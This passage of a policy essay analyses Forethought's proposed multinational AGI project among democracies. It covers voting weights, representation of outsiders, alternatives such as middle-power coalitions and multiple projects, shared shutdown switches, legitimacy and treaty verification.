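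This model assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent, but a war or a financial crisis could push several countries towards authoritarian rule at once. If there were a 3 per cent chance of a crisis that affected all four leaders in this way, the total risk would be at least 3 per cent. The result also depends on how many leaders have to agree, not on how many countries belong. Under the founders' rule, six would have to agree to a major decision. If the treaty omitted that rule and companies held the 23 per cent, one would be enough, and the risk would be 20 per cent again.

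### Why only democracies, and for how long

Forethought gives three reasons for not including every country on equal terms. First, the United States would probably refuse to give up that much power. Second, a survey found that 64 per cent of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Third, most of the gain in representation comes early. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents hundreds of millions of people multiplies the number represented by over a hundred million, while expanding it to all eight billion multiplies that number by only about another ten.

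The last reason depends on measuring each expansion by how many times it multiplies the number of people included. That may be sensible if the goal is a variety of moral views, since a few large democracies already contain most of them. It is a poor measure if the goal is to include everyone who is owed a say, because including the rest of the world would add over seven billion people, far more than the first step did. Also, respondents who like strong leaders at home might still want protection from a strong leader abroad.

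Countries' votes would be weighted, and the weights would be fixed. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by increasing its population, which AGI might make very easy if digital minds counted as citizens. But fixed weights could become badly unfair as populations changed.

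Partly for this reason, the arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with a temporary arrangement, and its permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. However, everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, whereas a lead in AGI could grow. Forethought leaves open how members could enforce a promise against a country with a decisive advantage.

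A deadline after AGI may therefore come too late. It would be safer to negotiate the permanent terms when models reach an agreed level of capability below AGI, and to suspend further training if the talks fail. The threat of suspension would give the United States a reason to complete the talks.

### People and governments outside the project

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9 per cent of the world's population. Even if the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carried votes, India would get only about 1 per cent of the total. The author regrets that the founding group is so unrepresentative but thinks nothing fairer may be feasible.

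Governments outside the project might act before seeing how it used its power. Forethought warns that they could steal its models, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. It therefore wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. Providing the benefits is easier than making the promises credible, because a country has little reason to trust a body it could not punish for breaking its word. Regular payments and access for observers before AGI exists would be better evidence of good faith than a clause about what members will do afterwards.

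A closed group will also struggle to check its rivals. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) makes this objection to a similar proposal by Amodei. Ryan argues that inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition does not trust, and that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency served rivals as well as allies.

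Forethought's plan partly answers this objection, because China could buy equity and join. But the draft treaty does not create an inspectorate, and China would probably have to open its data centres to a project in which it could never outvote the United States. Under Plan A, China would at least inspect American data centres in return. A shared project could also let non-members inspect it.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for funding proposals, suggests that middle powers could serve as independent evaluators and as neutral parties that verify agreements. Canada or Germany could hardly be neutral about a project it partly owned, so this job would suit countries that had not joined the project.

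### Several projects instead of one

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has experts who can recognise another's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best systems, which gives everyone else more access. A single project could promise openness and access, but its leaders could break that promise more easily than a company could ignore its competitors.

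That note was mainly about a project closely tied to the American government, so adding foreign governments answers part of the objection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes seven features that a purely American project would need, including a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs, a separate team to monitor risks, and a way for staff to dispute decisions anonymously through a representative. These would be useful in a shared project too, since staff would notice a secret training run long before foreign governments did. But in an American project, all these bodies would ultimately depend on one government, whereas the foreign founders of a shared project could insist that the staff's warnings reach them as well.

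Middle powers could also build their own AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that countries without leading AI must either rely on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers can restrict access or read their data, or fall behind. It proposes a partnership that pools chips, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though many would have to be persuaded to move.

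Dependence on another country's AI is already a problem. In June 2026, an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Catching up would be difficult, however. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the computing power of 79,000 H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match this. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids and other settings where buyers care who controls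 the system.

Governments have taken only small steps towards pooling their AI efforts. In February 2026, Canada and Germany launched an alliance to expand secure computing capacity and reduce their dependence on others (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition, and Canada's prime minister reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

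A middle-power partnership could be a useful check on power even without building frontier models. Its engineers could audit American systems, and its members could bargain as a group. Forethought itself recommends that other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. But the joint project would then ban its members from training frontier models separately, so their expertise might fade just when they needed it. As a condition of joining, they should insist on keeping their own audit teams, with full access to the project's models.

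### Several hands on the off-switch

Another way to restrain a shared project is to make it easy to stop. Supporters of multi-state deterrence would concentrate most advanced chips in a few monitored sites and let a minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, switch the chips off remotely. As a last resort, individual states could attack the sites, which would be far from cities. It is uncertain whether any state would do this, as with Plan A's mutual destruction of compute.

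The number of states needed to use the switch matters a lot. Suppose that each of nine founders has a switch, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that hackers or a reckless leader will trigger it. If any one switch could shut everything down, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 8.6 per cent a year. If three founders had to act together and their failures were independent, it would be below 0.01 per cent. An American president who wanted to prevent a justified shutdown would then have to stop at least six of the eight allies from acting.

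Three out of nine therefore seems a reasonable compromise for training, where a mistaken pause wastes time and money. That threshold would be too low for the systems that run hospitals or banks, because a small group could threaten to switch them off to get what it wanted. The project should keep training and everyday services on separate switches, with a higher threshold for the services. It would need to do this early, because members will become more reluctant to use any switch as their economies depend more on the project.

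### Rule without consent, or something better than one ruler

A shared project could wrong two groups. If one government captured it, citizens of the other founding countries would lose control over their future. People in the rest of the world could be wronged even if nobody captured it, because they would live under decisions their governments had little or no part in making. On a rights-based view, being governed well by a foreign body does not make up for this lack of say.

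The instrumental defence of a shared project is that the realistic alternative may be worse. People everywhere have reason to prefer nine governments that restrain one another to one government that answers to nobody abroad. This defence is persuasive if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone and the founders' rule works, but much less so if the alternative is several well-regulated companies, or if the treaty lets the United States decide everything anyway.

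Even where the defence succeeds, it supports less than the project would claim. If two families are each about to seize a village's only well, the villagers may hope that the fairer family gets it without agreeing to obey that family. Similarly, Brazil might prefer the shared project to an American one without accepting a duty to follow its training limit. The project would need a separate reason to enforce the limit against Brazil, such as good evidence that a particular training run endangered people elsewhere.

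Domestic institutions would give outsiders almost no protection. Brazilian courts cannot order the project to do anything, and the founders' courts and parliaments answer mainly to their own citizens. The project could easily correct some of this by publishing reasons for its decisions and letting any country challenge the loss of its good standing before judges not appointed solely by the founders. These changes would meet part of Cohen's standard for a legitimate political process, though outsiders would still lack real representation. They would also make it harder for members to punish their rivals and excuse their friends.

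Members could verify training fairly well, because runs above 10²⁷ FLOP need large data centres and auditors inside the project could see how it trained its models. Members would find it much harder to prove that nobody had kept a secret copy of the weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Outsiders would see even less without inspectors of their own.

The proposed penalty, a loss of all AI-related trade, also seems too harsh. It might be tolerable today, but it could resemble a blockade once medicine, farming and banking depended on AI, and most of the people it hurt would have had no say in their government's breach. Refusing to sell advanced chips would put more direct pressure on the offending project. Members should be allowed to do that, and to stop sharing their most capable models, while leaving medical and other everyday services available.
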